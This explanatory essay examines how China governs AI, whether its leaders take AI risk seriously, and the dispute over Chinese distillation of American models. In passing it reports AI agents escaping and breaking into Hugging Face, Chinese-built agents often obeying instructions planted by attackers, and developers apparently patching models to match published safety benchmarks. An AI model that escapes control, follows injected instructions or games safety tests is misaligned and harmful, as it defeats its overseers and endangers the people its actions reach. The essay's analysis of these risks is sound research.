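# Is China Developing AI Responsibly? Its Leaders' Views on AI Risk, Its Conduct, and Its Share of AI Research

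## How China governs AI, and what "acting responsibly" could mean

China and the United States do more than any other countries to advance artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both now build systems that write software, plan long tasks and operate other programs with little supervision. Scientists and officials in both have warned that such systems could do serious harm, by helping people to attack others or by escaping human control. Experts hold opposite views on whether AI research and development in China is done with proper care for those dangers.

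Events in September 2026 could support either answer to whether China is developing AI responsibly. On 14 September, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That month, the internet company Alibaba also announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. That is far more than is common today, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

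Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville, who quotes the line for the China Media Project, a research group, thinks it is misleading because, in his reading, the Chinese state's first priority is political control. Some of this disagreement is about facts that outsiders cannot easily check, but much of it comes from ambiguous words. The Chinese term translated as "safety" also means "security". "China" can mean the ruling party, ministries with rival interests, competing companies, or scientists, many of whom work abroad. "Responsibly" is also vague unless someone specifies the conduct it requires.

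### Four terms

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security in Chinese, so translators have to choose. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, covered one TC260 meeting in spring 2026 under the headline "AI Security Takes Center Stage" in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) and "AI Safety Takes Center Stage" in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) points out that TC260's new framework also lists the loss of supplies through other countries' export controls as an *anquan* risk. Anyone who counts mentions of "AI safety" in Chinese documents will therefore count some things that an American safety researcher would call trade policy.

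Loss of control (失控) means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot correct or stop. A limited case occurred in July 2026, when agents from the American developer OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Chinese drafters use the phrase more widely. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) asks in its preface whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or master. The 2025 edition also refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (quoted in Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). That passage concerns terrorists learning about such weapons from a model, which could happen even if the model does what it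 is told.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Whether Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, also qualifies depends on how close to that level a model must be, though The Straits Times reported that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap in the summer of 2026. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Hugging Face's staff used one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July break-in.

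### Who decides

Political power in China lies with the Communist Party. Xi Jinping, its general secretary, leads the Politburo and the smaller Standing Committee within it. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, maps the bodies below these two in detail. He cautions that outsiders have only a limited view of the turf wars inside this bureaucracy and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

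On that account, senior leaders set the direction and give approval, and the agencies beneath them write almost all the rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the August 2025 "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. Three men connect the agencies to the senior leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the party commission on cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, chairs the party commission on science and technology. He Lifeng, a vice premier, handles trade negotiations with the United States and once ran the state planning agency, which his protégé now runs.

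The agencies divide the work roughly as follows.

| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most of the binding rules; requires developers to register and test models before launch |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among the ministries and leads the AI Plus plan |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them |
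| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds major research projects and advises the leaders on where the science is going |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Controls exports of technology |
| TC260, under the CAC | Drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under MIIT | Researches, tests and certifies AI systems |

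The CAC matters most for binding rules, and its origins explain much about them. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). For most of the past five years, his officials concentrated on the political content of model outputs. Over roughly the last two, by Sheehan's account, they have also taken on psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps). TC260 is closely tied to the CAC. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). Chinese companies that read TC260's voluntary guidelines therefore know that CAC officials helped shape them.

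The NDRC's role is newer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the gap with the United States alarmed Chinese leaders, who had spent two years disciplining their technology companies. They reconsidered the balance between control and growth, Sheehan writes, and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. Nobody announced this publicly, and it is unclear how well the arrangement works. It puts an agency whose main job is promoting economic growth near the centre of the system.

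CAICT has less authority than its papers and certificates might suggest. It issued its first certificates for "trustworthy" AI, covering facial recognition systems, in November 2021. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that observers often take its papers as a guide to MIIT's thinking, but MIIT's leaders need not follow them. Asia Society's analysts see the same gap between expertise and authority across the whole system, which they call "fragmented by design". No Chinese body both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has the power to act on its findings. CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does no testing of its own, though several of its members do.

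The companies train the models and decide, within the CAC's requirements, what to release and when. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are specialist developers, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet groups that build models alongside their other businesses. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that such companies have more room to act than the common picture of a top-down system suggests. Good evidence supports them. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" in a rule on synthetic media instead of the more sinister "deepfakes". Colville found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the CAC's standards on generative AI. Local officials also pursue their own goals. The Haizhu district of Guangzhou, for example, opened a bureau to attract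 and nurture AI companies, as Xinhua reported in *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*.

Some Chinese scientists influence AI policy without holding office. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, among the "policy entrepreneurs" who pressed the government to take an interest in AI safety. Such scientists' public statements may not reflect their private views, since a prudent Chinese academic does not contradict the party. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that they have considerable freedom to speak on matters where the leadership has not settled its view. Many of their warnings also come in Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be intended to deceive foreigners.

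### From a leader's phrase to a binding rule

Many official phrases come from Politburo study sessions. An expert lectures the leaders, Xi speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. Lower-ranking officials then read the summary to learn his preferences, as Paul Triolo explains in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. At the April 2025 session, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. That September, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

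Xi may not have ordered this work, and his words may only have lent weight to what was already under way. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised national emergency plan from February 2025 already contained similar mechanisms. The standard-setters also had detailed work plans before Xi spoke.

The case of AI agents shows more of the usual path:

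1. The State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025.
2. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on agents, in part to carry out that plan, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour.
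3. TC260 made agents one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).
4. By September 2026 drafting had begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would bind companies in a way that guidelines do not. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

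The AI Safety Governance Framework is an intermediate step on this path. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote its successive editions to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic statement. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the voluntary AI risk framework of an American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. That process has partly begun. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, a later TC260 draft mirrors the risk categories of the framework's 2025 edition.

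The path usually ends in "measures" from the CAC or a ministry, not a statute. China has no single AI law, and the model laws that scholars have drafted have no legal effect, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains.

Not every rule begins with a leader. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, Xi's outlook and party ideology, public and expert debate, and finally the bureaucracy. Proposals move back and forth among the layers. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers to ride dangerously, and readers were furious. Within a year regulators had added protection for such workers to their draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which they had started because the party worried about who chooses the news.

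China sometimes announces a proposal and publishes the plan to implement it at the same time. In July 2026, the NDRC and other departments published an action plan on international AI cooperation on the day the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) described the plan as implementing a proposal that China made at the same conference. Officials could not have written the eight-part plan that quickly, so the proposal must have announced work they had already finished. How far an idea has progressed is therefore better evidence of China's conduct than the rank of the person who voiced it.

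### Five tests and two standards

"Responsible" is too broad to judge in one piece. It divides into five questions, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Do Chinese leaders perceive the danger? Speeches and internal study material bear on this, and what leaders tell their own officials counts for more than what they tell foreign guests.
2. Do the rules address it? A strict rule can be strict about the wrong thing, as when a compulsory test checks a model's politics and ignores its skill at hacking.
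3. Do companies act on it? The evidence is what they test before release, what they publish about the results, and whether they have ever delayed or withheld a model.
4. Does the country hold back when safety requires it? This is the hardest to establish. American limits on chip sales slow Chinese developers whether or not they wish to go slower, so a modest pace does not prove restraint.
5. Does it limit military use? The armed forces follow AI through their own channels, and the civilian rules reveal little about them.

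A country can pass one test and fail the next. For example, its leaders might understand the danger well but decide to hurry anyway because they are more afraid of a rival getting ahead.

Each question can also be asked in absolute terms, about whether Chinese conduct is good enough to keep the danger acceptably low, or in comparative terms, about whether it is better or worse than that of American developers and officials. The comparative record is mixed. China requires developers to register models with the CAC before launch. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and an executive order of June 2026 only encourages them to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But CAISI's evaluators have worked closely with the leading American laboratories, and American nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models under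 top-secret conditions since 2024. Asia Society's analysts see no sign of equivalent arrangements in China.

Of the two standards, comparing countries is the fairer way to assign blame, since a country that stops alone may hand the lead to one that does not. But it is a poor way to judge danger, because two countries can be equally careless and both be dangerous. Asia Society's analysts conclude that neither government yet has an institution fit to govern frontier AI.

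The share of the world's AI research done by Chinese researchers is relevant to the question because it shows how much of the field Chinese decisions affect, though not whether those decisions are good.

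## The view that China takes the danger seriously and proceeds with care

People who defend China's record on AI safety are usually answering an American argument: China will not slow down for safety's sake, so an America that did would simply lose. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a remark that Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* sets beside warnings from senators of both parties. The favourable view is that China's leaders take the risks of advanced AI seriously and pursue development with care. As an argument it runs like this:

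1. A ruling party that prizes control has its own reason to fear machines that nobody can control.
2. China regulated AI early, and its industry stayed competitive. Caution is therefore affordable, and China has already imposed some.
3. Chinese leaders and diplomats have asked repeatedly for international rules on AI.
4. A government that has a motive for caution, has accepted some of its costs and keeps asking for common rules probably means what it says.
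5. So China takes the danger seriously and proceeds with care, and other governments cannot justify refusing to negotiate by assuming that China would refuse.

Each of the view's main defenders supports only part of this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, supplies the evidence for the third premise and wants negotiations. Brian Tse of Concordia AI comes closest to defending the whole argument. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment defends the second premise and rejects the fourth if it means taking Chinese assurances on trust. The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, but hardly anyone argues for it openly.

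### A party that wants to stay in charge

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues from the party's self-interest. Even the party's harshest critics accept that it wants above all to keep power, and a machine that far exceeded human abilities would take that power away. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reported that Tegmark thinks the hope of controlling such a machine is false. He told CNBC (2024) that the Chinese government would therefore have a reason not to build one even if the United States did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence applies the same reasoning to every state.

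Tegmark supports this view with a story about Elon Musk, who reportedly told Chinese officials that a superintelligence, not the party, would control China. Tegmark says the officials reacted strongly and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is weak evidence. CNBC could not immediately reach the foreign ministry for comment, and China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in force from 2022. The 2023 rule on generative AI, which Tegmark seems to mean, was mainly meant to stop chatbots from producing forbidden content.

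The argument also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they expect their engineers to keep a superhuman machine under control, their wish for power gives them a reason to build it. Reuters found, in a report carried by The Standard, that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology whose risks can be contained by standards and state oversight.

China also has to consider what the United States might build. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if America alone developed superintelligence, with the party falling or the country ceasing to be a great power. Leaders who expected that might race to stay in control. Tegmark's reasoning applies to Washington too, yet the American government called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

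Tse's claim about expert opinion bears on whether people in China share the belief that the argument depends on. He told Reuters in September 2026 that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". That difference matters because two groups can accept the same list of dangers and spend their money on different ones. Agreement among experts, who only advise, also does not establish that the officials who make the decisions agree.

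Tse goes further in his Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, arguing that China's leaders regard safety as a prerequisite for speed. He cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. He adds that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. These figures show how active the regulators were, but not which dangers they addressed.

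Tse does not call for a halt to AI development. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he discussed cooperation on shared red lines, frameworks for managing risk and protocols for emergencies.

### Regulated and still competitive

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version in June. The next day Sheehan (2026) countered in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI during four years in which it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. Stanford counted 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025 and 59 from American ones, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint.

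Sheehan concedes that the rules made some companies wait several months in 2023 to learn whether regulators would let them launch, and led others to leave generative AI for industrial applications. Barron's adds that the cost of compliance can favour rich incumbents such as Alibaba and Tencent over smaller firms.

He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy. He does not think regulation caused China to catch up, and he does not want Washington to copy China's approach. He does give some credit to the way China regulates. Officials issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help shape. Years of meetings with developers also taught regulators how the technology works, which made enforcement more reasonable. But he acknowledges that American companies, with much more money and computing power,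 have recently regained part of their advantage.

Lu Wei makes the bolder claim that strict security "safeguards innovation". He is vice chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group that the internet regulator supervises. Tse makes a similar point about brakes. Sheehan's evidence does not support either claim, since an industry can grow in spite of its rules.

Sheehan needs only one counterexample to refute the claim that a country that regulates AI must lose the race, but his case is much weaker evidence that China proceeds with care. The 2023 rule delayed launches, but a company could keep training its next model while it waited for permission. A rule that forced a developer to stop training, or to shelve its best model because it was too good at hacking, would be a far greater burden, and China's experience so far doesn't show how its industry would cope with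 such a rule.

### MIRI's collection of signals

The third premise rests on public statements, many of which MIRI has gathered in a short memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo first appeared in April, and a MIRI newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), credits it to Joe Rogero. It opens by claiming that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, citing that year's national AI development plan. Rogero says his purpose is to compile statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The rest is a list of quotations with footnotes and very little commentary.

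The October 2026 revision has 13 entries. Seven come from the party-state: two from Xi Jinping, and one each from Premier Li Qiang, Vice Premier Ding, the ambassador to the United Nations, the foreign ministry and the standards committee TC260. Another is the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with the United States and other countries in 2023. The other five come from scientists and scholars, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of them. Every explicit mention of extinction or "existential" risk is in these five entries. The officials talk about loss of control, reckless competition and the need for common rules.

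The entries also cover different subjects. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which a leader could accept without worrying about superhuman AI. Li called for a governance framework with "broad consensus" without naming a particular danger.

MIRI's changes to its list affect how well the list supports this view. The April version included The Economist's interpretation of a July 2024 meeting of the party's Central Committee, whose official report listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters. The Carnegie Endowment also thought that report potentially significant. This was the only entry about a text that party leaders addressed to their own ranks. The July version dropped it and added Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, so every official in the list was now addressing a foreign or mixed audience. In October MIRI added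 TC260's new framework, which partly filled the gap because it is aimed at Chinese developers. MIRI also removed its statement that Xi had warned AI "could escape human control". In the words MIRI quotes, Xi calls for measures to prevent loss of control, which is slightly weaker.

A collection of favourable quotations cannot show how typical they are. Rogero did not set out to record how often the same officials urged companies to move faster, and the memo does not include this information. The quotations also cannot show what the speakers did next or which limits they would accept.

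That last question matters most for MIRI, because it campaigns for an international halt to all AI development until researchers have solved the problem of making it safe. MIRI believes this is the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction. A halt would need Chinese consent, so MIRI has a reason to look for signs of it. The treaty it has drafted would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. It would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve much smaller runs on site. Asking for a global framework, as a diplomat might, does not amount to agreeing to American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

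MIRI does not ask readers to rely on the quotations alone. Its full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI said he would not want to take other countries "at their word" and would insist on verification. The memo is best read as a reason to open negotiations rather than a forecast of their outcome.

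### Can anyone assume that China would refuse?

Read that way, the third argument is fairly strong. China has asked for talks for years, which counts against dismissing them on the grounds that China would refuse. Doubts about whether the requests are sincere weaken the argument only somewhat, because negotiators can test an offer by proposing terms that include inspections.

Defenders sometimes also infer from China's awareness of the risks that countries can coordinate. The introduction to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, calls international coordination "therefore quite possible". But two governments can both understand a danger and still fail to coordinate if each waits for the other to slow down first.

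This view was partly tested in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development while tightening controls on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei had written about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. It also found that Chinese technologists and policy experts more often doubted the idea than rejected it, and that a few influential people expressed interest in private. But it says this community is "in no way embracing pacing".

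Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for a research firm, similarly argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China's rejection of a plan designed to keep it behind is poor evidence of how it would respond to a plan that bound China and the United States equally.

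Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects less from negotiations than MIRI does. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country make its own systems safer out of self-interest, while the two exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities. In his view, American officials could not simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claimed to take a risk very seriously, but they could usually tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side had thought hard about it. He would walk away if Chinese officials treated safety as something to trade for access to American chips.

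Better evidence about China might not change many minds in Washington. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, asked people there how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that none had a clear answer. She concludes that the objection to slowing down comes more from anxiety than from any measurement of Chinese capabilities.

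### What the view has to show

A few credible signs of Chinese willingness are enough to show that Washington should not assume China would refuse. MIRI's quotations may already provide them.

The claim that China proceeds with care needs much more evidence, because China would have to pass all five tests of responsible conduct. Speeches bear only on the first, whether leaders perceive the danger. Defenders of the claim most need an example of China giving up speed or military advantage that it could have had. Chinese consent to outside inspection of its largest training runs would be better evidence than more speeches.

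## The view that China's AI safety is about political control and catching up

Sceptics can accept that Chinese officials worry about AI, but think they worry mostly about threats to the party's hold on power and to China's place in the race with the United States. On this view, Chinese "AI safety" mainly serves political control and national advantage, and foreigners are wrong to assume that the phrase refers to the dangers they themselves fear.

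In a July 2025 essay for the China Media Project, Alex Colville based his case for this view on official language. He was responding to Western researchers and developers who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of safety converging. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) bases his case on the nature of the party-state. Remler works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and once led AI policy in a State Department technology office. He calls the argument for cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant", whatever its merits on narrow technical questions. American officials complain more narrowly that Chinese developers catch up by copying American models.

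### Obedient models

Colville starts from the companies' safety pledge of December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had seen the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on preventing catastrophe. Colville thinks a CAC standard published in March 2025 is a better guide to what the companies meant. Drafters had been working on the standard since at least February 2024, so the companies knew what to expect when they signed. The standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", the party's official creed. One set of sample test questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

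A model could pass such tests and still help someone break into a hospital's computers. It could also do harm without malfunctioning, by behaving as the tests require. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI) named none and praised the government's work for minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

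Three chatbots and a few questions are a small sample. Remler reports a more systematic test by the American testing centre CAISI, which put 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to several models and measured how often the answers repeated party talking points. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results reflect the models' training and not a filter in an app. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 percent and an updated R1, released four months later, scored 25.7 percent. American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent.

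Remler concludes that ideological alignment is deepening "with every new model", but his numbers don't support "every". Only DeepSeek's two versions allow a comparison over time, and an Alibaba model in CAISI's next report scored about 14 percent, well below the updated R1.

The order of a list is also weak evidence of how regulators enforce it. Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards. He shows that political security is listed first, but not how much attention the other risks get.

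### Cheap words and useful friends

Sceptics give little weight to China's calls for global rules, because speeches are not binding and can win support abroad. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Johanna Costigan argues that Xi's remarks about respecting other civilisations are not aimed at policymakers in Washington. China is courting countries that have no frontier AI developers, which is most of the world. Kendra Schaefer describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She wants to see more countries join before she calls it a success.

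Remler adds that Beijing prefers the United Nations for governing AI because it can build coalitions there and keep nongovernmental organisations out. He thinks Chinese diplomats leave "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what it means at home.

The argument weakens the favourable view, which relies heavily on speeches to foreigners, but does less to support the sceptical one. A government that really feared losing control of AI would also give speeches and look for allies, so the speeches are consistent with either view. The argument is weakest when applied to what Xi tells his own officials.

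### Companies that cannot refuse

Two Chinese laws from 2017 require companies to help the intelligence and security services, and a policy called military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces benefit from civilian research. Remler infers that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a request from the party. The party also wants China to be strong in technology. Xi has called technology "the main arena of international competition", and the current Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies. If Remler is right, DeepSeek or Alibaba could keep a safety pledge only as long as the state allowed it.

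But a duty to assist the security services is not the same as an order to train faster, and Remler gives no example of officials overruling a developer that wanted to wait. If Cheng and Lim are right, Chinese companies also have more freedom to act than the argument implies. And if companies cannot refuse the party, they could not refuse an order to stop either, so Beijing might find a slowdown easier to enforce than Washington would. The argument therefore depends on what China's leaders want.

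### The threats in the CNAS report

Remler groups the dangers to the United States by the kind of power involved and by whether the Chinese Communist Party uses AI directly or benefits as Chinese models spread.

| Kind of power | The party uses AI directly | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Better military planning, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks | Hostile states, criminals and terrorists get capable models with weak safeguards |
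| Belief and perception | Surveillance, censorship and covert influence campaigns | Foreign users absorb party positions and expose their data to Chinese intelligence |
| Industry and technology | Faster manufacturing and research, at the expense of American producers | Governments and companies come to depend on Chinese models, which gives Beijing leverage |

His evidence is public and consists of benchmarks (standard tests), developers' documentation, threat reports from technology companies and accounts of how people use the models. He covers seven developers, though his summary includes Baidu where his main text has ByteDance. He complains, with some justification, that the most demanding Western evaluations usually leave out Chinese models. He says Britain's AI Security Institute has never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications.

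Remler finds that Chinese models from 2025 could handle simple hacking exercises but needed human guidance for attacks with many steps. He expected Chinese models to reach the level of a mid-ranking human operator sometime in 2026. He judges them useful to the armed forces for analysis and planning but too immature for the battlefield. Overall, he puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best American systems. His data end in April 2026, before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

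The findings about carelessness are more troubling. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 percent. Between releases, Tencent's models went from refusing 98 percent of a set of harmful biology questions to refusing 6 percent, and ByteDance's went from 96 percent to 7 percent. The refusal rates recovered after public benchmarks revealed the drop. Remler suspects that the companies were patching their models to match published scores.

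He then writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, which contradicts his own statement that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most questions about them. Even if the recovery in refusals was cosmetic, the developers did respond.

Some of Remler's most vivid cases involve American models. A group that was probably Chinese used Anthropic's Claude to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign, and OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese police that had planned a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Remler treats both as previews of what attackers could do with Chinese open-weight models. He argues that an American company can cut off a user, but nobody can cut off an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. He also cites leaked documents from the Beijing firm GoLaxy, which describe a system powered by the Chinese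 model DeepSeek that profiled people in Hong Kong and Taiwan and targeted them with propaganda.

Remler argues for measuring what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. That is sensible, but AI can threaten the United States without having been developed irresponsibly. A Chinese factory that uses AI to undercut an American one, for example, threatens American producers even if no one has been careless. Remler also sets aside most of the risk of AI acting outside human control, because it may not be unique to China. The parts of *Red Lines* most relevant to responsibility are therefore those about weak safeguards, agents that outsiders can hijack, and political distortion.

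### Distillation

Remler thinks Chinese developers have stayed close behind by copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student gains selected skills but not the teacher's full ability. In one openly published project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. That case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

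American developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about rivals distilling those models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

The accusations began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at far lower cost. OpenAI said it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told the Senate that DeepSeek's work was not "all above board", according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures a year later. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and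 attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and the data attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, it says, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

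The American government then made similar accusations. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memo that named no company (Defense One, 2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek copied, according to Help Net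 Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, but did not accuse it of ordering it.

Beijing's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence and repeated the ministry's countercharge that American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials were less combative in private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US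 official told Reuters, but made no concrete commitments.

Some outsiders also think the American case is exaggerated. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, quotes Elon Musk's testimony that distillation is "standard practice". She also cites Zilan Qian, who doubts that all the Chinese accounts reaching American models through middlemen are used to copy them, since students and professors use such accounts too.

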